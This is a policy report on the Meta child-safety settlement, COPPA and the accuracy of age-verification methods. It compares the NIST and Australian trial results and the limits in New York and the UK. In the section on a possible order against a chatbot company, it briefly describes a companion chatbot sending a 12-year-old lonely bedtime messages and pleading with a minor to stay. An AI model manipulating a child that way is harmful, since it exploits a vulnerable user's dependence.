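The states also alleged that when Meta blocked a child's Facebook account, it could often tell which Instagram account belonged to the same child but chose not to act on that information. In an internal memo from 2020, an employee complained that Meta had made enforcement against under-13s a low priority because knowing about them put COPPA compliance at risk, which "incentivizes not knowing". Critics of COPPA have long inferred this motive from the wording of the law, but employees rarely describe it. Legally, deliberately avoiding a fact counts as knowing it, so the memo could have mattered a good deal at trial.

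The judge did decide one legal point that matters for chatbots. Meta had argued that COPPA does not restrict data a company collected before it learned that the user was a child. She rejected this because the statute requires parental consent for using a child's data as well as collecting it, and a company usually has to collect some data before it can learn a user's age. On this reading, a company that learns in the sixth week that a user of its companion app is 12 could not keep using what she wrote in the first five weeks without her parents' consent. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling, but its reasoning is not specific to social media.

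The judge also held that states can use COPPA to seek the profits a company made from children's data. The states said Meta kept training AI models, including generative ones, on data from accounts it had flagged as belonging to children. Meta answered that it marked such data as off limits for business purposes. The judge left this dispute for trial too.

The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August as a test case for California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. Eight days later Meta settled with more than 50 attorneys general from states and territories. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026) records Meta's position that it had always acted reasonably and lawfully. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether Meta had actual knowledge.

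### What Meta has to change

The judge signed the consent judgment the day the parties filed it, which gave Meta six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The main terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Users under 18 get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and cannot use them between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either limit. Meta must also silence notifications to minors from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and, from mid-August to mid-June, between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m.

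Meta must also hide like counts from minors, remove their access to filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer them a feed that is not personalised by an algorithm. It must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An injunction also bars the company from making further misleading statements about its safety features.

Much of the settlement's effect depends on parents. The judgment requires better supervision tools, but parents can remove the two-hour limit if they find it inconvenient. Many parents in boyd and Hargittai's survey had helped their children get around Facebook's minimum age, so some will presumably remove the limit too. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement relies too much on parental controls and does too little about algorithms that keep children on the apps. A default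 is still stronger than an optional tool because it applies to every family that doesn't change it.

The limits work only if Meta knows which users are minors. Within a year, it must be able to sort users into under-13s, teenagers and adults, with numerical caps on its errors. It must also remove the under-13s. A model that checks accounts for signs that they belong to a child will do part of this work.

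The judgment also contains a deletion rule. Meta said in court that it gave blocked users 30 days to prove their age, kept their data for another 45 days, and then took 90 more to delete it. A child's information could therefore remain for about five and a half months after Meta first suspected she was underage, and Meta acknowledged that the 45-day stage had sometimes lasted six months or a year.

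None of the terms California announced restricts what Meta's AI characters (companion chatbots with invented personalities) can say to a minor. The closest term commits Meta to maintaining and improving its existing safety measures for teenage content, but it sets no standard for a chatbot's replies. The night block would presumably stop a 15-year-old from talking to a character inside Instagram at 1 a.m., but no specific rule would prohibit the same conversation at 9 p.m. Meta had separately paused its AI characters for teenagers, but the pause is voluntary and Meta can end it at any time.

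### An independent auditor

FTC settlements have often relied on a company's own records, as the 2019 order against TikTok did. The Meta judgment adds an outside auditor, whom Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must choose together. Bansal and Hendrix report that the auditor can interview staff, inspect systems, read internal documents and raw data, and take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it.

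The audits improve on self-reporting. TikTok's sworn statement about removing children's accounts gave no error rate, which an auditor with the raw data could calculate. But the auditor's recommendations do not bind Meta, and the audits last five years, half as long as the payments. The states will also probably have to keep the reports confidential, according to Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that studies online platforms. If so, parents could not use them to judge whether Instagram is safe enough for their child.

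Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety manager who testified at the trial, pointed out that a company can install every feature a settlement requires without making young people any safer. He wanted "effectiveness obligations", under which an independent body would measure the harm that teenagers experience. The settlement does fund a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, but funding that research does not commit Meta to meeting a target.

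### The money, and the part that depends on rivals

Published totals for the settlement range from $17 billion to $18 billion because they cover different things. California's figure of up to $17 billion counts payments to the states over ten years, and PPC Land added up the amounts in the judgment's exhibits to get a maximum of $17.2 billion. Scientific American, citing Meta, gives about $12.7 billion in guaranteed payments and another $5.3 billion that depends on competitors. Meta's total may include costs beyond the payments to states, such as the research foundation. Bansal and Hendrix put the guaranteed part at $12 billion, more than forty times the penalty Epic Games paid under COPPA. Meta can easily afford the settlement, since even the full sum is roughly 1% of its stock market value and it has ten years to pay.

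Meta owes the contingent part only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under equivalent restrictions and take on comparable payments. (In its own statement, Meta names only TikTok and YouTube.) They could do so by settling with the states, through a law with the same effect, or through voluntary compliance that can be verified. If that happens, Meta's rules also tighten, to a daily limit of one hour and a night block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

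Meta (2026) publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to join, even though their agreement would cost it about $5 billion. A teenager who runs out of time on Instagram can open TikTok, and Meta would lose both her attention and the advertising revenue. Equal limits would remove much of that disadvantage. Julie Scelfo, who founded the campaign group Mothers Against Media Addiction, thought the appeal was about market share. Meta's commercial motive does not make the argument for equal limits wrong, because a limit on one app protects a minor less if she can spend the saved hour on another.

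If Meta agrees to stricter terms with any of the states, all of them get those terms within 30 days, which gives Meta a reason not to make concessions to a single attorney general. A new app can also undo the finding that the industry has adopted the rules. It would have to resemble the existing platforms and have at least 5 million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it, four months in a row. A companion chatbot might reach those numbers, but it would probably not count as similar enough to Instagram or TikTok.

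### Using children's data to find children

To build a model that recognises under-13s, a company generally needs examples of their accounts, and those examples are children's personal data. After the June ruling, using such data without parental consent looked like a violation of COPPA. The settlement removed most of that risk for Meta. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* reports that the attorneys general gave up their child-privacy claims over the data that the under-13 model needs.

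The arrangement is almost the reverse of the Kurbo settlement, in which the FTC made a company destroy any algorithm it had built with children's data. That company had used the data for its own product, but the states want Meta to build this detection system. The arrangement seems reasonable as long as Meta uses the examples only for detection, which the auditor should be able to check with its access to raw data. It also means that the system for removing children is built with data from children whose parents never consented.

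The states could release only their own claims, and the FTC was not a party to the settlement. The FTC has promised not to sue over age checks, but that promise covers data a company collects solely to determine age. Meta would presumably reuse photographs and posts that it first collected for other reasons, so the promise may not protect it.

### Objections, and the answers to them

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that Meta would have to check everyone's age to identify minors. In its view, the settlement "enshrines Meta's harmful surveillance into law" and exposes users of all ages to data breaches and government requests. It added that states could use data collected under the agreement in unrelated criminal investigations, for example into abortions. It also objected that minors will have less access to information, art and online communities.

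How much the checks intrude on adults will depend on the method. If Meta predicts ages from activity it already records, most adults may never have to show their face or a document, though those it mistakes for teenagers probably will. EFF's point about other uses of the data applies to any method, and the settling states do not appear to have answered it. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, presented robust age checks as one of the deal's benefits. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed more choice for families but warned about invasive checks for all users.

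Raúl Torrez, the attorney general of New Mexico, which had sued Meta separately and won, had the opposite complaint. He said in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) that he had hoped for "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors" and stronger protection against adults who target children in private messages. He still called the deal historic. Fairplay, the campaign group that opposed the TikTok settlement, praised the night block but wanted Meta to turn off, by default, the recommendation algorithms that can connect children with predators.

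Neither Meta nor California replied to Torrez directly. C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, said that teenagers move among dozens of apps and that the agreement's success depended on other platforms following Meta's lead. That is a reason for wider rules, but it does not explain why the rules omit chatbots. Bonta gave a better answer in his general defence of the settlement, which he said "addresses the concerns at the core of our lawsuit" and takes effect within months. The 2023 lawsuit was about compulsive use, deception and the data of under-13s, and states that settle can rarely obtain much that they did not sue over. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, likewise reminds disappointed campaigners that no party to a settlement gets everything it wanted.

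### The verdicts in New Mexico and Los Angeles

Losing two trials in the spring of 2026 probably made Meta more willing to settle. In March a jury in Santa Fe found 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million, or $5,000 for each violation. Meta lost the other trial, in Los Angeles, to an individual user. A verdict for one person can compensate her for an injury, but New Mexico, as a state, could also seek changes that would apply to every minor living there, and it did so in a second phase without a jury. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the community as a whole, and ordered it to pay another $567 million. His order also limits minors' use to 90 hours a month, tightens controls on contact from adults, and requires warnings and safeguards on AI chatbots, according to PBS's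 *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* and a Reuters report by Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones.

New Mexico did better than the settling states on money and on chatbots, but its gains are less secure. It won $942 million in all, while California, with about eighteen times as many residents, will receive between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion. The settlement limits time more strictly, since 90 hours a month is about three hours a day. The New Mexico order covers one small state and set Meta no deadline to introduce the safeguards, and the company said it would appeal. In April it had threatened to withdraw its apps from New Mexico. The settling states gave up a chance at a better result in exchange for changes that Meta has agreed to make.

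### What an order against a chatbot company could contain

States could bring a similar case against the maker of a companion chatbot, and their unfairness claim could be stronger. Section 230 limited that claim against Meta to three kinds of feature, but a court might let the states challenge a chatbot's harmful replies because the company's own model generates them. The company would probably argue that the First Amendment protects the replies. A deception claim would avoid most of that argument. If a company advertised its companion as safe while its own research showed that teenagers were becoming dependent on it, the states could use that research much as they used Meta's internal presentations.

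The terms on time would transfer easily but achieve less. If Nora's conversations lasted only 40 minutes each and ended before midnight, neither a two-hour limit nor a night block would have affected them. Silencing notifications would keep the app from interrupting her at school, but the companion could still send her messages at bedtime about how lonely it gets, because she would already be in the chat. An order would also need terms about the conversation. New Mexico's ban on romantic and sexualised exchanges is the obvious model, and the states could add a ban on pleading with a minor to stay and a duty to refer her to a crisis line.

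A court could build on the June ruling to limit how the company uses children's data. Once the company learned that a user was under 13, it would have to stop using her earlier chats and any memory it had stored about her until a parent consented. The states might let it keep some children's conversations to train a model that detects other children, as they did for Meta. That concession would be harder to justify than Meta's, since the conversations would include confidences like Nora's message about not wanting to wake up.

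An auditor would matter more for companion chatbots than in Meta's case, and would have a harder job. Anyone with a test account can see whether Instagram shows a like count, but finding out how often a companion flirts with a 14-year-old requires repeated long conversations. Reading real chats would show more about dependence, but it would expose the disclosures that a privacy law exists to protect. A court could limit the auditor to small samples with names removed and require the company to publish the failure rates, which would avoid the secrecy that Allen criticised.

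The clause about rivals would be the worst one to copy. Meta's agreement names a handful of large competitors that the states can sue or persuade. Companion apps are far more numerous, and a small developer can build one on a model anyone can download. If the stronger protections had to wait until every competitor adopted them, minors might never get them. Torrez was drafting a state law on chatbots in the days before the Oakland trial began, and a law would apply to all of those companies from the day it took effect.

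## How accurately age can be checked

Meta's two-hour limit, like any other protection reserved for minors, doesn't protect a minor whom the company mistakes for an adult. Companies can make this mistake less often, but they usually then restrict more adults by mistake.

### How the main methods work

Age estimation usually relies on a neural network trained on photographs of people whose ages are known. Rescorla and Cooper (2025), in *Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) Comments*, a response to New York's draft rules for social media, explain that such a system calculates a probability for each possible age and typically reports the most likely one. An estimate of 19 can therefore leave a substantial chance that the person is 17. The user supplies a selfie or a short video, and the software can estimate age from it without identifying the person. The vendor usually also checks that the camera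 is filming a live person rather than a picture on another screen.

To verify their age, users typically photograph a driving licence or passport. Software reads the birth date and may compare the portrait with a new selfie. This gives an exact age, but the company or its vendor also receives the user's name, document number and often home address, along with the portrait and any selfie.

Age prediction uses information that a company already holds. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it combines analysis of images, text and users' interactions to find underage accounts. Other vendors infer age from an email address by looking for records connected with it. These methods are convenient because they require little or nothing new from the user, but the company has to analyse material that people wrote for other purposes, which on a companion app would include things they told the chatbot in confidence.

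A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could reveal much less. A government agency first issues a digital credential containing the user's birth date and signs it so that nobody can forge it. To show a website that the user is over 18, her phone calculates a proof that it holds a validly signed credential with a birth date before the cut-off. The website can check the proof, which does not reveal her birth date or name. Rescorla and Cooper want New York to require this technology once the makers of phone operating systems widely support it. It would protect the privacy of people who have identity documents, but it would not help anyone without them, and it cannot show that the person holding the phone is its owner.

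### NIST's tests of face age estimation

The most extensive public tests of face age estimation come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST says developers from any country can submit an algorithm for free, at most once every four months. The agency runs it on photographs that the developers never see. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025), a presentation by the scientist who leads the tests, lists 22 algorithms from 16 developers. The photographs include 6.2 million from visa applications, 2.7 million from border crossings, 1.5 million police mugshots and 1.1 million from immigration interviews.

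NIST's basic measure is the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between the estimated and the true age. In 2014 the best algorithm had an error of 4.3 years on the visa photographs, and it came within five years of the true age for 67% of them. By October 2024 the leading algorithm, from the French company Idemia, had an error of about 2.8 years on immigration photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. The two figures come from different photographs and are averaged differently, so they are better evidence that accuracy improved than of how much it improved.

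An average error of under three years is large for a 17-year-old who is only months from the legal threshold. Rescorla and Cooper report that even the best algorithms in NIST's evaluation had more than a 25% chance of estimating a 17-year-old as 18 or over, so a company that relied on such an estimate alone would treat at least a quarter of 17-year-olds as adults.

The results look much better when the threshold is well above 18. NIST's Challenge 25 test, named after the practice of asking shoppers for identification if they look under 25, measures how often an algorithm estimates that people aged 14 to 17 are over 25. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the German company Dermalog had the lowest rate of these false positives in the update of 15 May 2026, at 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. False negatives are people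 old enough to pass whom the algorithm places below the threshold. An algorithm from Onfido, a company owned by Entrust, had false negative rates of 6% for women and 12.8% for men, the lowest and second-lowest in the evaluation so far.

Accuracy also varies by sex and region of birth. In the 2025 results for people aged 14 to 30 in good-quality photographs, Hanaoka reported average errors ranging from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. Errors were larger for women than for men. Some gaps have since narrowed. Biometric Update reported that in February 2026 an algorithm from the American company ROC had the lowest error of any submission for people born in West Africa, at 2.5 years for men and 2.9 for women. Both errors are still well above the 1.8 years reported for Eastern European men in 2025.

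NIST uses country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, so these comparisons reflect skin tone only indirectly. They also don't show whether the errors are overestimates or underestimates. If an algorithm tends to overestimate the ages of one group, more minors in that group pass as adults. If it tends to underestimate them, more adults in the group have to prove their age some other way. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) therefore reports both the average signed error and the average absolute error for each group.

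Most of NIST's photographs are better than a teenager's selfie. The immigration photographs have a plain background, and officials had people take off their glasses, according to NIST. The border photographs, taken with a webcam, are closer to ordinary use because many are poorly lit or show the head at an angle. NIST's age evaluation does not cover attempts to fool the camera, or what a company does when an estimate fails. A company's real error rate may therefore be higher than its vendor's score implies.

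In Hanaoka's results, Idemia's average error fell from 3.0 years to 2.0 when its algorithm also received an earlier photograph of the same person at a known age. With the same addition, the average error of Yoti, a British vendor, fell from 3.0 years to 2.6. This method could help a social network more than a new companion app. Instagram holds years of photographs for many users, but a chatbot company that has only text would first have to collect some.

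### Australia's trial

Before Australia's minimum age for social media took effect, the government commissioned the Age Assurance Technology Trial, which tested whole products and not only the algorithms inside them. The trial included more than 60 products from 48 providers, and school students were among the testers. The products used documents, faces, behaviour and parental controls. In results published in 2025, the organisers concluded that companies could check ages privately and effectively, though no single method suited every service.

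The detailed results were less encouraging for young adults. Rescorla and Cooper took these figures for Yoti's face estimation from the trial's test report:

| True age | Adults wrongly classed as minors |
|---|---|
| 18 | 53% |
| 19 | 50% |
| 20 | 32% |
| 21 | 11% |
| 22 and over | 0% |

These false negatives are for one product, and other vendors may do better or worse. But they show how a good average can be misleading. A service whose users were mostly over 30 would wrongly reject almost nobody, while one popular with students would wrongly reject many.

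Vendors can also make a product look better by choosing what to count as a success. Rescorla and Cooper warn that some count an attempt as a success whenever the photograph was clear enough to produce an estimate. By that standard, a system succeeds even if it estimates that a 19-year-old is 16. Buyers need to know how often the estimates were right, with separate figures for minors, for adults and for each year of age near the threshold.

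The Age Check Certification Scheme, the British company that ran the trial, also certifies age-checking products for a fee. That gave it relevant expertise, but also a commercial interest in the industry's growth. The trial's error tables are a safer guide than its overall verdict, because readers can use them to judge whether rejecting half of all 19-year-olds is acceptable.

### Why a safety margin moves the errors onto adults

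Companies often deal with uncertainty in age estimates by setting the threshold above the legal age. If the law requires users to be 18, a company might accept only those whose estimated age is at least 21. Fewer minors pass, because the software would have to overestimate their ages by more than three years. But adults aged 18 to 20 fail even when the estimate is correct.

Suppose that age estimates vary around the true age in a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. The estimates are then off by 2.4 years on average, which is near the better results in NIST's tests.

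| Estimated age needed to pass | 17½-year-olds who pass | 19½-year-olds who fail | 30-year-olds who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 43% | 31% | almost none |
| 21 | 12% | 69% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 0.6% | 97% | 5% |

Real errors do not follow a perfect bell curve, and Hanaoka cautions that they can be lopsided. But the trade-off remains, because moving the threshold does not improve the estimate. Only a better algorithm or a second source of evidence can reduce both kinds of error at once.

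Adults who fail a face scan can usually try another method, often an identity document. A high age threshold therefore leads to a document check for nearly every young adult. If a companion app required an estimated age of at least 25, a typical 19-year-old would submit a selfie and then her driving licence.

### Numerical limits in the Meta judgment and New York's rule

Until recently, laws tended to require "reasonable" or "effective" age checks without specifying how many errors were acceptable. The Meta judgment and New York's rule both set numerical limits. New York's attorney general issued the rule on 28 July 2026 under the state's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, and it takes effect on 25 January 2027. It applies to platforms whose users spend at least 20% of their time on personalised feeds of material from other users. These platforms must establish that a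 user is an adult, or get a parent's consent, before showing that user a personalised feed (ZwillGen, *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark*, 2026).

These are the highest false positive rates that each text allows, with the Meta figures from ComplexDiscovery and New York's from Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect*:

| True age | Meta, bought methods | Meta's own methods, year one | Meta's own methods, year two | New York |
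|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and under | – | – | – | 0.1% |
| 8 to 12 | – | – | – | 1% |
| 13 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| 14 and 15 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 2% |
| 16 | 10% | 14% | 10% | 8% |
| 17 | 10% | 14% | 10% | 15% |

Meta has a year to make sure that the age-checking methods it buys from vendors meet their limits. Its own methods have looser limits, and for ages 13 to 15 they never have to match the bought methods. In exchange, Meta has to supervise its own methods continuously. The states presume that Meta is complying if it uses a certified outside method as the vendor specifies, but they make no such presumption for Meta's own methods. An accredited outside body has to test both kinds of method every year.

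The judgment sets different rules for children under 13. Meta must make its best efforts to match the lowest false positive rate of any qualifying commercial product with the model that finds them, rather than meet a fixed percentage. At the end of the first year, Meta proposes a "reasonably achievable" target for removing under-13s in the second year, and it must explain any shortfall to the auditor. Fortune reports that when Meta removes a child's account, it will also check the ages of the child's friends.

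The best face estimation in NIST's tests cannot meet either set of limits at a threshold of 18, so companies will need a safety margin, a second method or both. The limits get looser as minors approach 18, which is sensible because a 17-year-old with adult settings is probably at less risk than a 9-year-old with them, and is far harder to recognise as a minor.

### Why the two sets of figures are not comparable

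The two texts count different things, so their figures don't show that New York is stricter at 16 and Meta's judgment stricter at 17. The Meta rate is the share of users aged 13 to 17 whom Meta wrongly identifies or predicts to be adults, excluding cases where the user evaded the check. If a 15-year-old gets past a face scan by holding up her older sister's photograph, her case does not count towards the 3%.

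New York's rate leaves out inconclusive results and users who refuse to provide data, so a blurred selfie that produces no estimate does not count as an error. The rule separately requires each method to detect at least 98% of evasion attempts in testing. Rescorla and Cooper object that this figure means little without a standard list of tricks, because a tester can make any system look good by choosing easy ones. They add that trying to meet the figure could harm privacy if, for example, a platform collected precise locations to catch people disguising which state they were in.

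New York's second limit partly closes the gap left by inconclusive results. For at least one of the methods a platform offers, false positives and inconclusive results together must stay under the same percentages. The final rule lets a platform treat someone as an adult if every method was inconclusive and the platform has no other knowledge that the person is a minor. Without the second limit, a platform could satisfy the rule with methods that were rarely wrong only because they were usually inconclusive.

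The age bands differ too. The Meta judgment sets one 10% limit for 16- and 17-year-olds together, while New York tests each age separately. A method that passes 5% of 16-year-olds and 15% of 17-year-olds would meet the Meta limit if the two groups were the same size. Comparing the two standards properly would mean testing one product on the same group of teenagers and counting evasions and inconclusive results the same way, which neither text requires.

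Both also apply the limits to individual methods, but most services will let a user who fails one method try another, which gives minors more chances to pass. If two methods each wrongly accept 15% of 17-year-olds and their errors are unrelated, 28% will pass at least one. For this reason, Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* recommends testing the whole sequence under future rules.

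### What the limits mean for a million users

Suppose a hypothetical platform has 1,000,000 users, of whom 60,000 are aged 13 to 15, 40,000 are 16 or 17, and 900,000 are adults. It checks ages with a bought method that performs exactly at the limits in the Meta judgment. The method wrongly passes as adults 3% of those aged 13 to 15 (1,800 people) and 10% of those aged 16 or 17 (4,000 people). As a result, 5,800 minors get the adult version, and the other 94,200 get the protections.

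If the method wrongly classes 8% of adults as minors, it restricts 72,000 adults, who make up 43% of the 166,200 people restricted. The share is this high, even though the method is right about 92% of adults, because the platform has nine times as many adults as minors. If the method wrongly classed only 2% of adults as minors, it would restrict 18,000 adults, or 16% of the people restricted.

The 8% is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a face scan. If 22% of the adults were aged 18 to 21, spread evenly across those years, Yoti's error rates from the Australian trial would give almost exactly 8%. The rate would be much lower on a platform with older users.

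A second method would reduce the number of restricted adults but require some to give up privacy. If 85% of the 72,000 had an identity document and agreed to show it, 10,800 would remain restricted. The platform or its vendor would have handled the documents of the other 61,200 adults only because they looked young.

Neither set of percentages in the table limits how many adults a company may misjudge. New York requires testers to measure false negatives but sets no maximum. In the draft rule, the attorney general's office argued that platforms already have an incentive to let adults prove their age. The argument has some merit, since an adult who cannot use the full service may leave. But Rescorla and Cooper point out that extra methods and customer support cost money, so a platform may decide that helping the last few per cent of adults is not worth the expense. They proposed a cap on the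 share of adults who fail every method a platform offers, but admitted that there was too little evidence to choose a number. The final rule has no such cap.

### People without documents, and groups misjudged more often

The adults most likely to fail a face scan are also among the least likely to have an identity document. Rescorla and Cooper cite a 2020 survey in which 15% of Americans aged 18 and 19 had no valid government-issued photo ID, compared with 4% of those aged 20 to 24. Checks based on email addresses also fail many young adults. The vendor Verifymy reports that its product failed to confirm adulthood for 11% of men and 18% of women aged 18 to 24, and did no better for those aged 25 to 29.

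Offering several methods helps, but how much is unclear. If failures were unrelated, about 8% of 18-year-olds would fail both Yoti's face scan and a document check. The true figure could be higher, because the same circumstance can make several methods fail. For example, someone who recently moved to the United States may have neither an American document nor an email address with much history.

Minors have even fewer documents, which matters when the legal threshold is below 18. A 16-year-old trying to prove she is over 13 may have no photo ID, or her parents may keep her passport. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary of her work, Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology also writes that face estimation more often misclassifies people of colour, transgender and nonbinary people, and people whose disabilities affect their appearance. The center campaigns against broad age-verification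 mandates, but its concern about ethnicity is consistent with NIST's results by region of birth.

A platform can meet New York's limits even if its age checks are less accurate for one sex or ethnic group. The NYC Health Department (2025) pointed out that the draft rule did not require methods to stay within the limits for each group. If a method wrongly passed 8% of 17-year-olds in one half of the population and 22% in the other, it would average 15% and comply. The department, which otherwise supported the draft, asked the attorney general to correct this. The final limits still vary only by age.

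The final rule does more for people without documents. According to Inside Privacy, a platform that accepts government ID must generally offer another method too, and at least one way to appeal must also work without ID. The rule also requires platforms to keep records of each user's age status, and of how and when they established it, for at least five years. The Meta judgment requires prompt deletion of most data collected for an age check, but not of the resulting "teen" or "adult" label. So even after a platform deletes a selfie, the most sensitive item in an age check, a record of the check remains.

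Outsiders will have trouble finding out how well these age checks work. New York does not require platforms to publish their certification reports, although both the health department and the Knight-Georgetown Institute asked for more openness. Certifiers also face little competition. The Age Check Certification Scheme, which ran the Australian trial, describes itself in *Implementation of the New York SAFE for Kids Act* (2026) as the only accredited body then offering certification against the two technical standards that New York names.

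### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI began introducing age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer accounts in January 2026. The company said its model uses a user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active and patterns of use over time. If the model predicts that someone is under 18, ChatGPT applies extra restrictions, for example on graphic violence and on sexual or violent role-play. OpenAI said it would also apply them when it was not confident about a user's age, a policy that protects more minors but also restricts more adults.

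An adult whom the model mistakes for a minor can restore full access through Persona, an identity-checking company, usually by taking a selfie. Adults complained online that ChatGPT had treated them as teenagers, and some objected to giving another company a face scan to correct OpenAI's mistake. Estimating age from a selfie can also go wrong. A 19-year-old student whose habits resemble a younger teenager's may well look like one too, and she would then need a document to prove her age.

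OpenAI published no error rates when it introduced the system, so nobody outside the company could compare it with the limits set for Meta or in New York. Those limits do not apply to ChatGPT, because the Meta judgment binds only Meta and New York's rule covers feeds of material from other users, not private conversations with a chatbot. California's age signal will give chatbot companies another source of information, but it relies on the age an account holder enters when setting up a device.

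The signals OpenAI named are indirect. A teacher preparing lessons and a pupil doing homework can ask similar questions at similar hours. A companion app might have better evidence, because people tell a companion about their lives. Nora, the 12-year-old with the false birth year, mentioned her school by name in her messages, which would be good reason to doubt that she was 19. But a model would need some of those messages before it could predict her age, so she would probably have spent days or weeks in the adult version first.

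Complaints are a poor way to find minors whom an age-prediction model has classified as adults. Adults who lose features have a reason to appeal, but a 12-year-old who has gained access to the adult version has every reason to keep quiet. To estimate how often the model makes this mistake, a company would have to test it on accounts whose owners' ages it had established independently, including many that belong to minors.

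## Compulsory age checks in Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia have made age checks compulsory nationwide, so there is now evidence of how companies, minors and adults respond to them. Britain requires age checks for people who want to see certain material, mainly pornography. Australia has set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. Both countries started with websites and social networks and have since extended their rules to companion chatbots, for which there is far less evidence.

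### What Britain's law requires

The Online Safety Act 2023 defines a child as anyone under 18. Since January 2025, services that publish their own pornography have had to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep minors away from it. In July 2025 a similar duty began for services on which users post material. It covers pornography and content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, but requires age checks only where a service does not prohibit such material. A social network that bans pornography in its terms can rely on moderation instead, even though some pornography will get through.

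Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act. Unlike New York, it has set no maximum error rate. In its guidance, it asks for methods that are accurate, reliable, fair and hard to trick. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) lists seven that can qualify: face estimation, matching a face to a photo ID, and checks through a bank, a credit card, a mobile network, an email address or a digital identity service. Asking users to state their own age does not qualify.

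The law increased the number of completed age checks on the 32 services that Ofcom studied from 3 million in the first half of 2025 to 69 million in the second half. On the pornography sites among them, 68% of the checks used facial age estimation.

### Many fines, few payments

By July 2026 Ofcom had opened 23 investigations covering 88 adult services, and 73% of those services had either introduced age checks or blocked British users. Compliance is highest among the most popular sites. All of the ten most popular pornography sites had checks in June 2026, as did 64 of the top 100, up from 41 the previous August. Another ten of the top 100 blocked British users, which left 26 open to anyone. Among less-visited sites, a quarter or fewer had checks, which is a large gap because people in Britain visit around 20,000 pornography services, according to Ofcom's *Children's passive online measurement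 pornography services report*.

Ofcom has had much less success collecting its fines. Oliver Griffiths, who runs its online safety work, told a House of Lords committee in October 2026 that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, contributing £135,000 between them, less than 2% of the total. Griffiths (2026) explains in *Online Safety Act* that most of the companies are small and based overseas, and that some chose countries where company registers reveal little about who owns them.

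Even an unpaid fine can change what a site does. In July, Ofcom (2026) announced that the provider of fapello.com had blocked British users in a case that ended with fines of £630,000. In September, another site introduced age checks as Ofcom (2026) fined its provider £730,000. One reason may be that Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a site's income or block it in Britain, though only while the site is breaking the rules and not merely because a fine is unpaid. Griffiths asked the committee to consider changing this. He expects larger companies to pay because they have British assets that bailiffs could seize, but Ofcom has yet to test that.

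Ofcom has since fined four more pornography providers a total of £875,000, as CaraComp's *Age Verification Laws* (2026) reported in December. It is also investigating the company behind Pornhub, one of the first large sites to introduce checks, over whether those checks comply (Ofcom, 2026).

### Where the visitors went

Visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after July 2025. Sites that introduced checks lost visitors sharply, while traffic to sites that never introduced them stayed broadly stable, so the checks probably caused much of the drop. The drop probably overstates how many people stopped watching, because the data miss anyone who connected through a VPN, a tool that can make a user appear to be in another country. Ten of the 17 unchecked sites that Ofcom followed gained visitors, and one rose from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000. American studies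 cited by Ofcom found a similar shift to sites without checks.

Traffic data cannot separate minors from adults, so Ofcom also tracked the phones, tablets and computers of a panel of children aged 8 to 14. In a month, 8% of them opened a pornography site. Half of those children visited only sites with age checks, while the other half visited sites where pornography was freely available. Overall, 87% of the visits lasted less than 30 seconds, so many children probably saw a request for proof of age and left.

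Five children on the panel had visited pornography sites both before and after the duties took effect. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight. One of them, a 14-year-old boy, had used only Pornhub before but visited 25 pornography sites afterwards. Five children are too few for a national estimate, but their browsing shows that a check can work on one site without keeping a determined teenager from pornography. Search engines made it easier to switch sites. When Ofcom searched Google for general pornographic terms, a third of the first-page results led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British users. On Bing, in a separate test that used a different method, the share was 54%.

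Companion apps could see a similar migration, though the market is smaller. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025. Many reach their users through Apple's or Google's app store, and a store can remove an app that ignores the law. This gives regulators an option they lack with pornography websites, though it would not help with companions that run in a web browser.

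### Social media and dating apps

Ofcom's surveys and tracking data found little change in minors' experience outside pornography sites:

| Measure | Around or before July 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Minors asked to prove their age who met more than a birth-date question | 25% | 43% |
| 11- to 17-year-olds who recalled harmful content in the past four weeks | 70% | 73% |
| 11- to 17-year-olds who saw something inappropriate that upset or scared them | 29% | 24% |
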